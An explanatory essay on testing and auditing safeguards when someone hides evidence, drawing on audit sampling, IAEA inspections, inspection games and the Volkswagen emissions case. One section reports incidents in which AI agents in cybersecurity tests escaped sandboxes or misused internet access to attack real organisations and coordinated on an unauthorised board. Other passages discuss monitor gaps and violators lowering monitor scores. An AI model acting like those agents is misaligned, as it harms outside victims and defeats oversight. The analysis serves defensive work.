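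The two-team estimate is still useful as a rough lower limit on the total number of flaws when both teams had the whole system in scope. If the estimate is far above the number of flaws found, the owner has good reason to keep testing. If the two numbers are close, the teams may have found nearly everything, or they may have missed the same kinds of flaws. The second explanation is less likely if the teams used different methods.

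### How often people find the same flaw

Researchers have also measured how often different people find the same flaws in widely used software. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained data on more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year.

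*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a higher figure, based on more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and other software. It estimates that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people or groups within a year.

Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that skilled specialists had kept for their own use, and they could not count rediscoveries by people who also kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that had been reported to developers, often in programs with large bounties, so many people were probably searching the same places with similar tools. An attacker's secret flaw is probably more like those in the RAND collection, and a typical bounty finding more like those in *Taking Stock*.

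By either estimate, at least 80% of flaws go a year without a recorded second discovery. An owner can't assume that testers as good as the attackers will find the same flaws. A low overlap also suggests that many flaws remain unfound. By the two-team formula, a group that rediscovers 15% of another group's findings has found roughly 15% of all the flaws.

### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

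Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, used an extreme example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to show that effort alone protects a large system poorly. In it, a product has a million flaws, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. One attacker with a day job can spend 1,000 hours a year looking. The defenders have the source code, large teams of experts and help from allied governments, which give them ten million hours of testing a year.

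With a million flaws to find at a rate of one per billion hours each, anyone who searches will find one every 1,000 hours on average. In a year, the attacker therefore finds about one flaw and the defenders about 10,000. The chance that the defenders have found the particular flaw that the attacker found is

$$1 - e^{-10{,}000{,}000/1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

Anderson calculated that the defenders would find 100,000 flaws in a year, with a 10% chance that the attacker's flaw was among them. Both figures are ten times what the paper's own inputs produce. The error overstates the defenders' chances, so correcting it strengthens the argument. Anderson also expected the defenders to find the attacker's flaw within ten years. At ten million hours of testing a year, they would have about a 10% chance of finding it by then and would need 69 years for an even chance.

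The defenders have done 10,000 times as much work as the attacker and found 10,000 times as many flaws, but the attacker needs only one flaw they have missed. A penetration test that finds hundreds of flaws can therefore be excellent value and still leave the owner nearly as exposed to an independent attacker as before.

### When many findings do protect the owner

The result depends on how many flaws the product has. Suppose it has fewer flaws, each correspondingly easier to find, so that the attacker still finds one per 1,000 hours, and the defenders still have ten million hours.

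| Flaws in the product | Average hours to find a given flaw | Chance that the defenders find the attacker's flaw within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 99.995% |

With only 1,000 flaws, the defenders will find nearly all of them and can repair them before the attacker gets far. If each flaw took a billion hours to find, as in the original example, the defenders would find about ten in a year, but the attacker would have about a 0.1% chance of finding any. Either way, having fewer flaws helps the owner, which is one reason engineers try to keep sandboxes small and simple.

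The argument also weakens if flaws come in families that a single repair can remove. Suppose the million flaws belong to 1,000 families of 1,000, and each family has one underlying cause. The defenders then need to find only one flaw in the same family as the attacker's, and their chance of doing so within a year rises from 1% to 99.995%. They must also find and repair the cause, not just block the example they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If this holds widely, it would give the developers of AI filters a similar advantage.

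Defenders also benefit when some flaws are easier to find than others, because the attacker will probably find an easy one first. The rediscovery rates of 6% to 20% are well above Anderson's 1%, though they come from different amounts of searching and do not directly test the example. They suggest that real software has fewer flaws than Anderson assumed, or that its flaws vary more in how hard they are to find.

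In a 2014 speech, the security specialist Dan Geer based a policy proposal on the same question. He suggested that the US government offer ten times the going rate for every newly discovered flaw on the market and publish them all so that developers could repair them. This would use up the attackers' supply if flaws are scarce, but would hardly reduce it if they are as plentiful as in Anderson's example.

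### AI agents outside their test environments

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents acting as penetration testers had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. As in the Iowa courthouse case, much depended on what the tester was allowed to attack and who had made that clear.

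| Case | Did the testers intend to allow internet access? | How the agents reached real systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | No | They broke out through an unknown flaw |
| Anthropic's models, in tests built by the company Irregular | No | A misconfiguration had left the connection open |
| OpenAI's models, in tests run by Irregular | No | A misconfiguration had left the connection open |
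| AISI's tests | Yes | They used the permitted connection for purposes outside the task |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its agents had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. They used a flaw in a service inside the research environment that supplied them with software. The flaw was previously unknown, unlike the documented weaknesses that researchers plant in SandboxEscapeBench.

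The timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows the limits of repairing only known flaws. On 27 June, a monitor raised an alarm about an earlier intrusion by agents into the same service, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The service failed on 4 July, and over the next two days engineers found and repaired the flaw behind that intrusion. The tests resumed on 7 July, and from 8 July agents used a different flaw to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after another alarm.

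The engineers had repaired the flaw they knew about, and the system would have passed a retest limited to that flaw. But the agents had strong reasons to keep looking for another. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another on an unauthorised message board. When a task is impossible, agents can spend a long time attacking the systems around the one being tested.

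### Six runs among 141,006

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six runs had led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could search for the hidden text. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the time of the report.

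The sandboxes failed to contain the agents, which affected systems outside them without needing to defeat a barrier. Checking the outgoing connections before the tests began would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic says that such checks, or monitoring the runs as they happened, would have helped reveal it sooner.

Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, the chance that 1,000 runs would show nothing is

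$$\left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{1000} \approx 96\%.$$

A tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, but these were not, because four of the six were repeats of the same test with the same target. Counting them as three incidents instead of six runs raises the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 runs to 98%.

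Runs also differed widely from the average. Anthropic later simulated one incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The original rate was probably so low because few runs combined an open connection with a target the agent could not reach. An attacker who could arrange both conditions would see a rate much closer to 80%.

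The count of six runs was also too low. Anthropic's first search had missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a program to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and a Claude model to review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the search would be very likely to catch another, and the reviewers already knew what such cases looked like.

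Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the agents said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the agents' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had been reckless in pursuing the task. The misconfiguration explains how the agents reached real systems, but a more careful agent would have stopped when it saw that the systems were real.

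### When the connection was open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different failure. The Institute ran one of its exercises 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it.

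AISI says that this was not a sandbox escape. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and no agent tried to break into AISI's own systems. That description is fair, since the sandbox was meant to protect those systems and did. But it is less reassuring to people outside the sandbox, because an agent that reaches them affects them the same way whether it was given internet access or broke out.

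Agents misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or 8%. At that rate, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in 36 independent runs. Mythos 5 alone misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Still, the difference from Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 is far too large to come from chance. The tests used different tasks, models and connections, so neither rate shows how often agents misbehave in general.

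OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. Most human testers would have called the client at that point, but the agents had no instruction to do so.

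The cases call for different precautions. A routine scan can find an open connection. Finding an unknown flaw in a sandbox takes a penetration test, perhaps by agents as capable as those the sandbox has to contain, and even that test may miss a flaw that the next agent finds. Neither a scan nor a penetration test would have prevented AISI's incident. Preventing it would have required clearer limits on the task and a person or an automated system monitoring the agents while they worked.

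Monitors can also have gaps in their scope. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test for the AI evaluation group METR. METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of relevant agent traffic at OpenAI was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

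### Repairs and new rules by December 2026

OpenAI shut down the internal model that had caused most of the damage and blocked the test involved. In its technical report, it commits to running high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one unknown flaw should no longer be enough to get past them. It also plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly. Under the old practice, staff had let the test run on 27 June. When a monitor raises a severe alarm, they should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

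OpenAI says its new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the comparison after it knew what the attack looked like. Anthropic's tests of its monitors had mixed results. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Others, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

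Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, set new requirements for the organisations that run the tests, and then resumed testing, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Anthropic's own pre-release tests now also include an exercise with a misconfigured environment and no permitted solution. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and stopping conditions, which rules of engagement usually cover.

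AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. By 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. It was then able to resume most of its evaluations.

Outsiders have examined some of the incidents. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces a summary by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Anthropic's agreement gives METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The wider access matters because Anthropic's first search missed an incident that fell outside the transcripts it covered.

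The models have improved unevenly. In Anthropic's simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The next test therefore needs a sandbox that can contain an agent trying to escape.

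## Audit sampling when someone is hiding the evidence

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for further incidents because programs did nearly all the reading. When people have to read the records, they can usually check only a sample. Financial auditors face the same limit with a company's invoices, and they have detailed rules for drawing and interpreting a sample. These rules work well for finding honest mistakes, but a thief will try to keep the evidence out of the sample, or make it look normal in case an auditor picks it.

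### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Most audit samples follow one of two standards. One is the international standard, ISA 530, which national regulators publish in their own editions, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The other, for audits of US-listed companies, is *AS 2315* from the PCAOB, which oversees those companies' auditors.

Under both, the auditor first defines the population, which is everything the conclusion has to cover, such as a year's payments. The auditor then sets the tolerable error, which is an amount of money if the question is whether the accounts are right, and a rate if the question is how often staff skip a required approval. The confidence level is the chance that the sample would give a warning if the real error were larger than the tolerable error.

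In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable deviation rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items contains no deviations. The PCAOB considers this result good enough, which agrees with the rule of three. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation 19% of the time and at most two 42% of the time. Under the standard, two deviations are too many, and the auditor decides whether one is acceptable.

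The right confidence level depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Guidance from NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, for plant-health inspectors mentions 99% for plants that growers will plant in the ground, where a pest could spread, and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers.

Sampling risk is the risk that the sample happens to differ from the population. Non-sampling risk covers every other way of reaching a wrong conclusion, such as examining a forged invoice and failing to recognise it. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk. A reviewer who recognises half of the bad records they read has only a 50% chance of finding the one bad record in a file of 1,000, even if they read the whole file, and people miss a larger share of bad records when those records are rare. The PCAOB standard suggests that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling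 risk negligible, which seems optimistic when someone has forged documents to deceive the auditor.

IAASA's edition requires the auditor to count a sampled item as an error if its paperwork is missing and no other check is possible. Otherwise a thief could hide a theft by losing the paperwork. A reviewer of AI logs could likewise count any conversation whose text has disappeared as an error.

The other rule is for finding items that never entered the records. An auditor cannot find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones, so the PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents and checking that each shipment has a matching sale. Similarly, even a perfect review of the agent traffic that OpenAI monitors would miss the traffic that METR found was not eligible for monitoring. A reviewer could start from an independent source, such as billing data, and check that each entry has a matching log.

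### Smaller samples on the strength of other evidence

Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. AS 2315 includes a model for deciding how much risk the sample may carry:

$$\text{risk allowed for the sample} = \frac{\text{overall risk}}{\text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{analytical risk}}.$$

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would miss it, and analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's other checks, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, would miss it too. If the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5% and puts these three at 100%, 50% and 30%, the sample can have a 33% chance of missing a serious error. With a tolerable error of 5%, the auditor then needs 22 clean items instead of 59.

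That saving is sensible if errors are accidental. But a finance director who can override the controls may also be able to adjust the figures the auditor compares. If so, both checks fail together, like the two filters that miss the same unfamiliar attacks, and the overall risk is about a third instead of 5%.

Standard-setters are currently changing the rules on fraud more than those on sampling. A revised fraud standard, ISA 240, takes effect on 15 December 2026. It will require auditors to stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit and avoid designing checks that favour management's account, according to the *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) from IAASB, the board that writes the international standards. Proposals from IAASB (2026) would revise three more standards, but not ISA 530, which covers sampling. The British edition of ISA 530, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), keeps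 the same definitions as the Irish one.

### Discovery sampling

An auditor who suspects fraud needs only one forged invoice to start an investigation, so the sample has to be just large enough to contain at least one. The auditor does not need to estimate how common the fraud is. Auditors call this discovery sampling, although the term appears in neither ISA 530 nor AS 2315.

An ISO (2022) standard for product and process audits has a similar first stage, which accepts a batch immediately only if the sample contains no bad items. It also allows smaller samples when the auditor has more reason to trust the source. This saves work if the source is honest, but it gives a dishonest source a reason to build a good record first.

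Suppose $d$ of $N$ records are bad and a reviewer checks $n$ of them at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ equally likely samples, and $\binom{N-d}{n}$ of them contain no bad record. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-d}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

With a single bad record this is just $n/N$, so a 95% chance of catching it takes 950 checks out of 1,000.

| Bad records among 1,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
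|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 50 | 57 |

A simpler formula that nuclear inspectors use gives 259 for ten bad records, which is close enough for planning. All these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a bad record on sight.

According to both auditing standards, the size of a large population has almost no effect on the sample needed. This is true if the auditor wants to exclude a given *rate* of errors, but someone hiding a crime needs a certain *number* of bad records, however many genuine ones there are. If there are ten bad records, the auditor has to check about 26% of the population whatever its size, which means 258 records in a file of 1,000 and about 259,000 in a file of a million.

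### Sampling by money value

Auditors can improve the odds by giving larger items a higher chance of selection. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor draws individual dollars at random and examines the invoices that contain them.

Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices worth $10 million, and one of them is a fake for $500,000. If an auditor checks 60 invoices at random, the chance of finding the fake is 0.6%. If the auditor instead picks 60 dollars at random and checks the invoices that contain them, the chance is 95%, because the fake contains 5% of all the dollars. Splitting the theft into 500 fakes of $1,000 doesn't help the thief when the auditor samples dollars, since the chance of finding at least one is still 95%. When the auditor samples invoices, the thief does much better with the single large fake.

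The method works because the thief cannot make a fake invoice less likely to be in the sample without also stealing less. It is poor at finding amounts that are too low, since a debt the company has left out of its books has no recorded dollars to sample.

Reviewers of AI logs have no obvious equivalent of money for weighting their samples. They could select longer conversations more often, but a short answer can be as harmful as a long one. A good weight would be something that a violator can reduce only by doing less harm.

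### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Suppose a company keeps a log of a million conversations with its model, ten of which are harmful, and its reviewers have time to read 1% of them. If they choose 10,000 at random, the chance that they read any of the ten is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

If auditors recognise only 80% of the harmful conversations they read, their chance of finding one drops to 7.7%. At a minute per conversation, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to read the 259,000 conversations required for a 95% chance.

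A monitor can help by ranking the conversations from most to least suspicious, so that reviewers read the top 1%. If each of the ten harmful conversations independently has probability $r$ of ranking in that 1%, the reviewers will read at least one with probability $1-(1-r)^{10}$.

| Chance that a harmful conversation ranks in the top 1% | Chance of reading at least one of ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
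| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 1%, no better than random | 9.6% |
| 0.1%, because the violator can lower the score | 1.0% |

Even a mediocre monitor is a large improvement on random reading. With $r$ at 20%, it misses four out of five harmful conversations, but the reviewers still have an 89% chance of reading at least one of the ten. The main doubt is whether the monitor catches each conversation independently, as that figure assumes. If one person wrote all ten in the same style, the monitor may rank them all high or all low, and the chance could be as low as 20%.

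In the last row of the table, violators know how the monitor assigns its scores. They can keep their conversations out of the top 1%, and the reviewers do worse than they would with no monitor. The review still looks thorough, because the reviewers read 10,000 conversations and probably find some minor offences by people who didn't try to hide them.

A safer plan is for reviewers to read the 5,000 most suspicious conversations and 5,000 others at random. A violator who defeats the ranking completely then still has a 4.9% chance of having a harmful conversation read. If the ranking works, and each harmful conversation has a 15% chance of being among the top 5,000, the reviewers will read at least one about 81% of the time. When the monitor is good, giving up half the ranked reading only slightly lowers the chance of reading a harmful conversation. The random reading also sets a minimum chance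 that no violator can lower by changing what they write, but that minimum is small, and raising it requires more reading.

This also fits Kerckhoffs's principle. The company can publish the whole procedure as long as nobody can predict the random draw, which acts as the key.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to plan for cheating from the start. Its inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. A plant's operator declares how much material each container holds, and the inspectors measure a sample of the containers. An operator working for a government that wants a bomb could empty some containers and falsify the records to hide the loss.

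The inspectors begin with a goal quantity $M$, the smallest diversion they want to be reasonably sure of detecting. For plutonium this is usually 8 kg, roughly what a first bomb would require. If each item contains an amount $x$, a diverter must empty at least $d = M/x$ items, rounded up. The chance that a random sample of $n$ items misses any particular one is $1 - n/N$. Treating the $d$ emptied items as independent, the chance of missing all of them is about $(1-n/N)^d$. Setting this equal to $\beta$, the accepted chance of missing a diversion, gives the Agency's formula:

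$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right).$$

Suppose a store has 100 items with 2 kg of plutonium each. Diverting 8 kg means emptying four of them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives $100 \times (1 - 0.1^{1/4}) = 43.8$, so the inspectors measure 44 items.

| Verification level | Intended detection probability | Items to measure, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 6 |
| Medium | 50% | 16 |
| High | 90% | 44 |

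The formula can slightly overstate the number of measurements needed because the emptied items are not quite independent, although it does not in this example. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three measurements in the cases that matter to inspectors.

A more serious simplification is that every item contains the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when amounts vary and the diverter empties as few items as possible. If two of the 100 items held 4 kg each, a diverter could take 8 kg from those two. A random sample of 44 would then catch the diversion 69% of the time instead of 91%. Measuring the two largest items every time would remove this advantage. Auditors similarly examine every item that could by itself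 contain an intolerable error.

### A few large thefts or many small ones

The diverter can take a little material from many items instead of emptying a few. Inspectors are then likely to select an affected item but will find it hard to notice that anything is missing. The IAEA therefore defines detection as selecting a falsified item *and* identifying it by measurement. It distinguishes partial defects from gross defects, where all or most of the material is gone, and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing.

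Suppose the diverter still wants 8 kg, and the inspectors have a quick instrument with an error of 10% and a slow one with an error of 1%. To keep false alarms rare, the inspectors investigate a shortfall only if it is more than three times the instrument's error.

| Taken from each item | Items affected | Items to select for a 90% chance of including one | Noticed by the quick instrument | Noticed by the slow instrument |
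|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg (all) | 4 | 44 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 kg (half) | 8 | 26 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2 kg (10%) | 40 | 6 | 2% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 kg (5%) | 80 | 3 | 0.6% | 98% |

If the inspectors measured all 44 items with the quick instrument, they would have only about a 33% chance of detecting a diverter who took 10% from each of 40 items. Measuring six items with the slow instrument instead would raise that chance to 96%. But six slow measurements would usually miss a diverter who emptied four items. The inspectors can cover both cases by measuring 38 items quickly and six slowly, which gives at least a 90% chance of detection in every row of the table.

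*An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) extends this to several levels, each using a more sensitive instrument on a smaller sample than the last. The extra precision is worthwhile because a diverter who knows that the inspectors have only the quick instrument will steal amounts too small for it to detect.

A diverter can take so little from each item that no single measurement reveals it. In a store of 1,000 such items, a diverter could get 8 kg by taking 8 grams, or 0.4%, from each, which is less than even the slow instrument's error. But if the inspectors average the differences across 100 items, the random error shrinks to about 0.1%, and they can detect a shortfall of 0.4%. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-byitem tests* analyses plans that add such a combined test because it detects small, widespread falsifications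 better. Averaging does not remove a systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument, because it affects every measurement in the same way.

Reviewers of AI logs have a similar choice of methods. Someone who wants help with a harmful project might ask for it in one flagrant conversation or spread the request across many that look harmless separately. A reviewer who judges each conversation by itself could read all of the harmless-looking ones and notice nothing. Catching both approaches takes a quick check of many single conversations and a closer review of the full history of a few accounts.

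### Choosing at random, after the records are fixed

The sampling formulas assume that the violator cannot predict the sample. If reviewers read every hundredth conversation, starting with the first, they read 1% of the log, but a violator who knows the pattern can avoid every conversation they read. A random starting point helps, as long as the violator does not learn it in time.

Timing also matters, because an operator who learns which containers the inspectors want to see could refill those and leave others empty. In one of the IAEA's methods for fuel factories, the operator submits operating data almost in real time, before knowing when the inspectors will come, and the inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The Agency can also inspect several plants in a country at about the same time, so that operators cannot move the same material between plants to have it counted twice.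 A company could apply the idea of early submission to AI logs by giving an outsider a sealed copy, or a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change, before anyone draws the sample.

### The detection probability that deters

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector and a potential violator who responds to the inspector's plan. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants first to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

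Suppose a violation is worth $b$ to the violator if nobody detects it and costs them $c$ if somebody does, compared with obeying the rules. If the detection probability is $q$, the violation is worth on average

$$(1-q)b - qc.$$

A violator who cares only about this average will obey the rules once it is negative, which happens when

$$q > \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

To deter someone, the inspector needs a detection probability above 50% if the penalty equals the gain, but just over 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain. Deterrence can therefore require much less auditing than near-certain detection. In the log of a million conversations, reading a random 1% gives a 9.6% chance of catching someone who needs ten harmful conversations, which is enough to deter them if the penalty is more than about 9.5 times the total gain. For someone who needs only one harmful conversation, the penalty has to exceed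 99 times the gain.

False accusations make deterrence harder because they reduce the benefit of obeying the rules. If an honest person has a chance $\alpha$ of paying the same penalty by mistake, the detection probability required for deterrence becomes $(b+\alpha c)/(b+c)$. With a penalty of nine times the gain and a 5% chance of a false accusation, it rises from 10% to 14.5%.

The inspector also has to keep inspecting when nothing seems to be wrong. If nobody cheats, an owner will be tempted to cut inspections because they look like a waste of money, and violators who expect this will start cheating again. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which the inspector gains an advantage by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The inspector should announce the probability of an inspection but never the dates. The announcement deters only people who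 believe it, so an independent record of past inspections would help.

### When the violator can count inspections

In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed how to spread a few inspections over a longer period. In a small example, an inspector can make only one visit in two days, and a violator can act once, on either day. The violator sees whether the inspector comes on the first day. The violator gains 1 if the violation goes undetected and loses 1 if it is detected.

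Let $p$ be the probability that the inspector comes on the first day. A violator who acts that day gains $(1-p) - p = 1-2p$ on average. One who waits gains $p$ on average, by acting safely on the second day if the inspector has already come and doing nothing otherwise. The inspector does best by making these equal, at $p = 1/3$, which still leaves the violator an expected gain of 1/3.

No choice of $p$ deters the violator here, because a violation is safe after the only inspection. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a much more general version with many periods, several inspections and varying rewards. If the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the violator obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, but the schedule offers no protection after the last one.

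If an inspector decides independently each day whether to visit, with a probability high enough to deter violations, no one can tell which inspection will be the last. The number of visits then varies, so the budget has to allow for months with many visits. Similarly, a company that reviews its logs could draw a new random sample every day instead of using up a fixed annual quota that its staff can count.

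### Violators whom detection does not deter

The threshold $b/(b+c)$ depends on the violator's gain and loss, not on the harm to anyone else, so it can be a poor guide when one act could be catastrophic. A 10% detection probability might deter nearly everyone from petty fraud, and the few who try it would do limited damage. But if one success could kill thousands of people, even a few undeterred people are too many, and discovering the act afterwards would not reverse the harm.

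The gain can also be very large compared with any available penalty. Von Stengel gives the example of a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the largest reward may come from the last theft, which gives the thief enough for a bomb. If that reward were worth 99 times as much to the thief as avoiding punishment, the inspector would need a detection probability above 99%. The inspector has a better chance of stopping the thief during the earlier thefts, when each one is worth less and there is still time to recover the material.

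A violator who is indifferent to punishment has $c = 0$, so only certain detection removes the expected gain. Such violators include people who expect to die in the attack and people whose only penalty is losing an account they can replace in a minute. It is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent, or whether the agent would take it into account. Reviewing a sample of an agent's logs can still reveal a problem for the developer to fix, but the developer should not assume that the reviews will deter the agent.

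Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify accepting some sampling risk, such as one that could by itself exceed the tolerable error. For an AI system, these items would be the actions that could cause a catastrophe in a single step. A safeguard has to check every such action before the action takes effect, so sampling is suitable only for harms that the owner can accept discovering late.

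## How long a test result stays valid

A test shows how a safeguard performed on the day. An owner who relies on the result a year later is assuming that:

1. The system still behaves as it did in the test.
2. Its surroundings have not changed in any way that affects it.
3. Attackers are no more capable than the ones the test covered.

The stability assumption is that the system, its surroundings and attackers' methods have not changed since the test. Developers change the system whenever they retrain a filter or put a new model behind it. The surroundings can change even if the system doesn't. A sandbox that held in January gives no protection in June if somebody has since opened its network connection, and a filter that fails open lets more through when traffic grows and time-outs become common. Attackers also learn new methods, usually without the owner noticing.

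### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A system can also behave differently after a test without anyone changing it, if it can recognise the test. Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the full emissions controls on only during official tests. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software used readings such as speed, steering-wheel position and air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, these readings matched the published procedure closely enough for the software to recognise it.

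More laboratory tests would not have helped. A thousand passes would have shown only that the failure rate in the laboratory was very low, and the cars would have kept polluting outside it.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University discovered the problem by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and driving them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, the first had emitted about half the limit and the second just over a third. The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

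The result was much more persuasive because the remaining car, a BMW, met the limit on every kind of route except a hilly one. Neither the instruments nor ordinary driving could therefore easily explain the other two cars' high emissions. The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The findings led US and Californian regulators to investigate. In September 2015, 16 months after the report, Volkswagen admitted what it had done when the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

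Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove cheating. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) notes that the European Commission's own researchers had reported such a difference in 2011. When national authorities retested diesel cars after the scandal, nearly all exceeded the emissions limits on the road, some by more than ten times, and illegal software was only one of the reasons. The road tests helped regulators decide what to investigate, but they had to investigate to establish the cause.

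### How regulators changed the tests

A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA (2015) told all carmakers to expect extra tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably encounter. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* quotes an EPA official as saying, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are." The emissions limit stays public, and only the choice of test is secret, like the random draw in an audit.

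The EU added a road test to its laboratory tests and made carmakers declare any software that alters the emissions controls. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had met the road limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre. Earlier cars built to the same generation of standards had averaged around 450 milligrams. But the road test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, and the European Court of Auditors warns that carmakers may now design cars to pass this test too. The Court recommends checking cars in use under conditions outside the test's limits.

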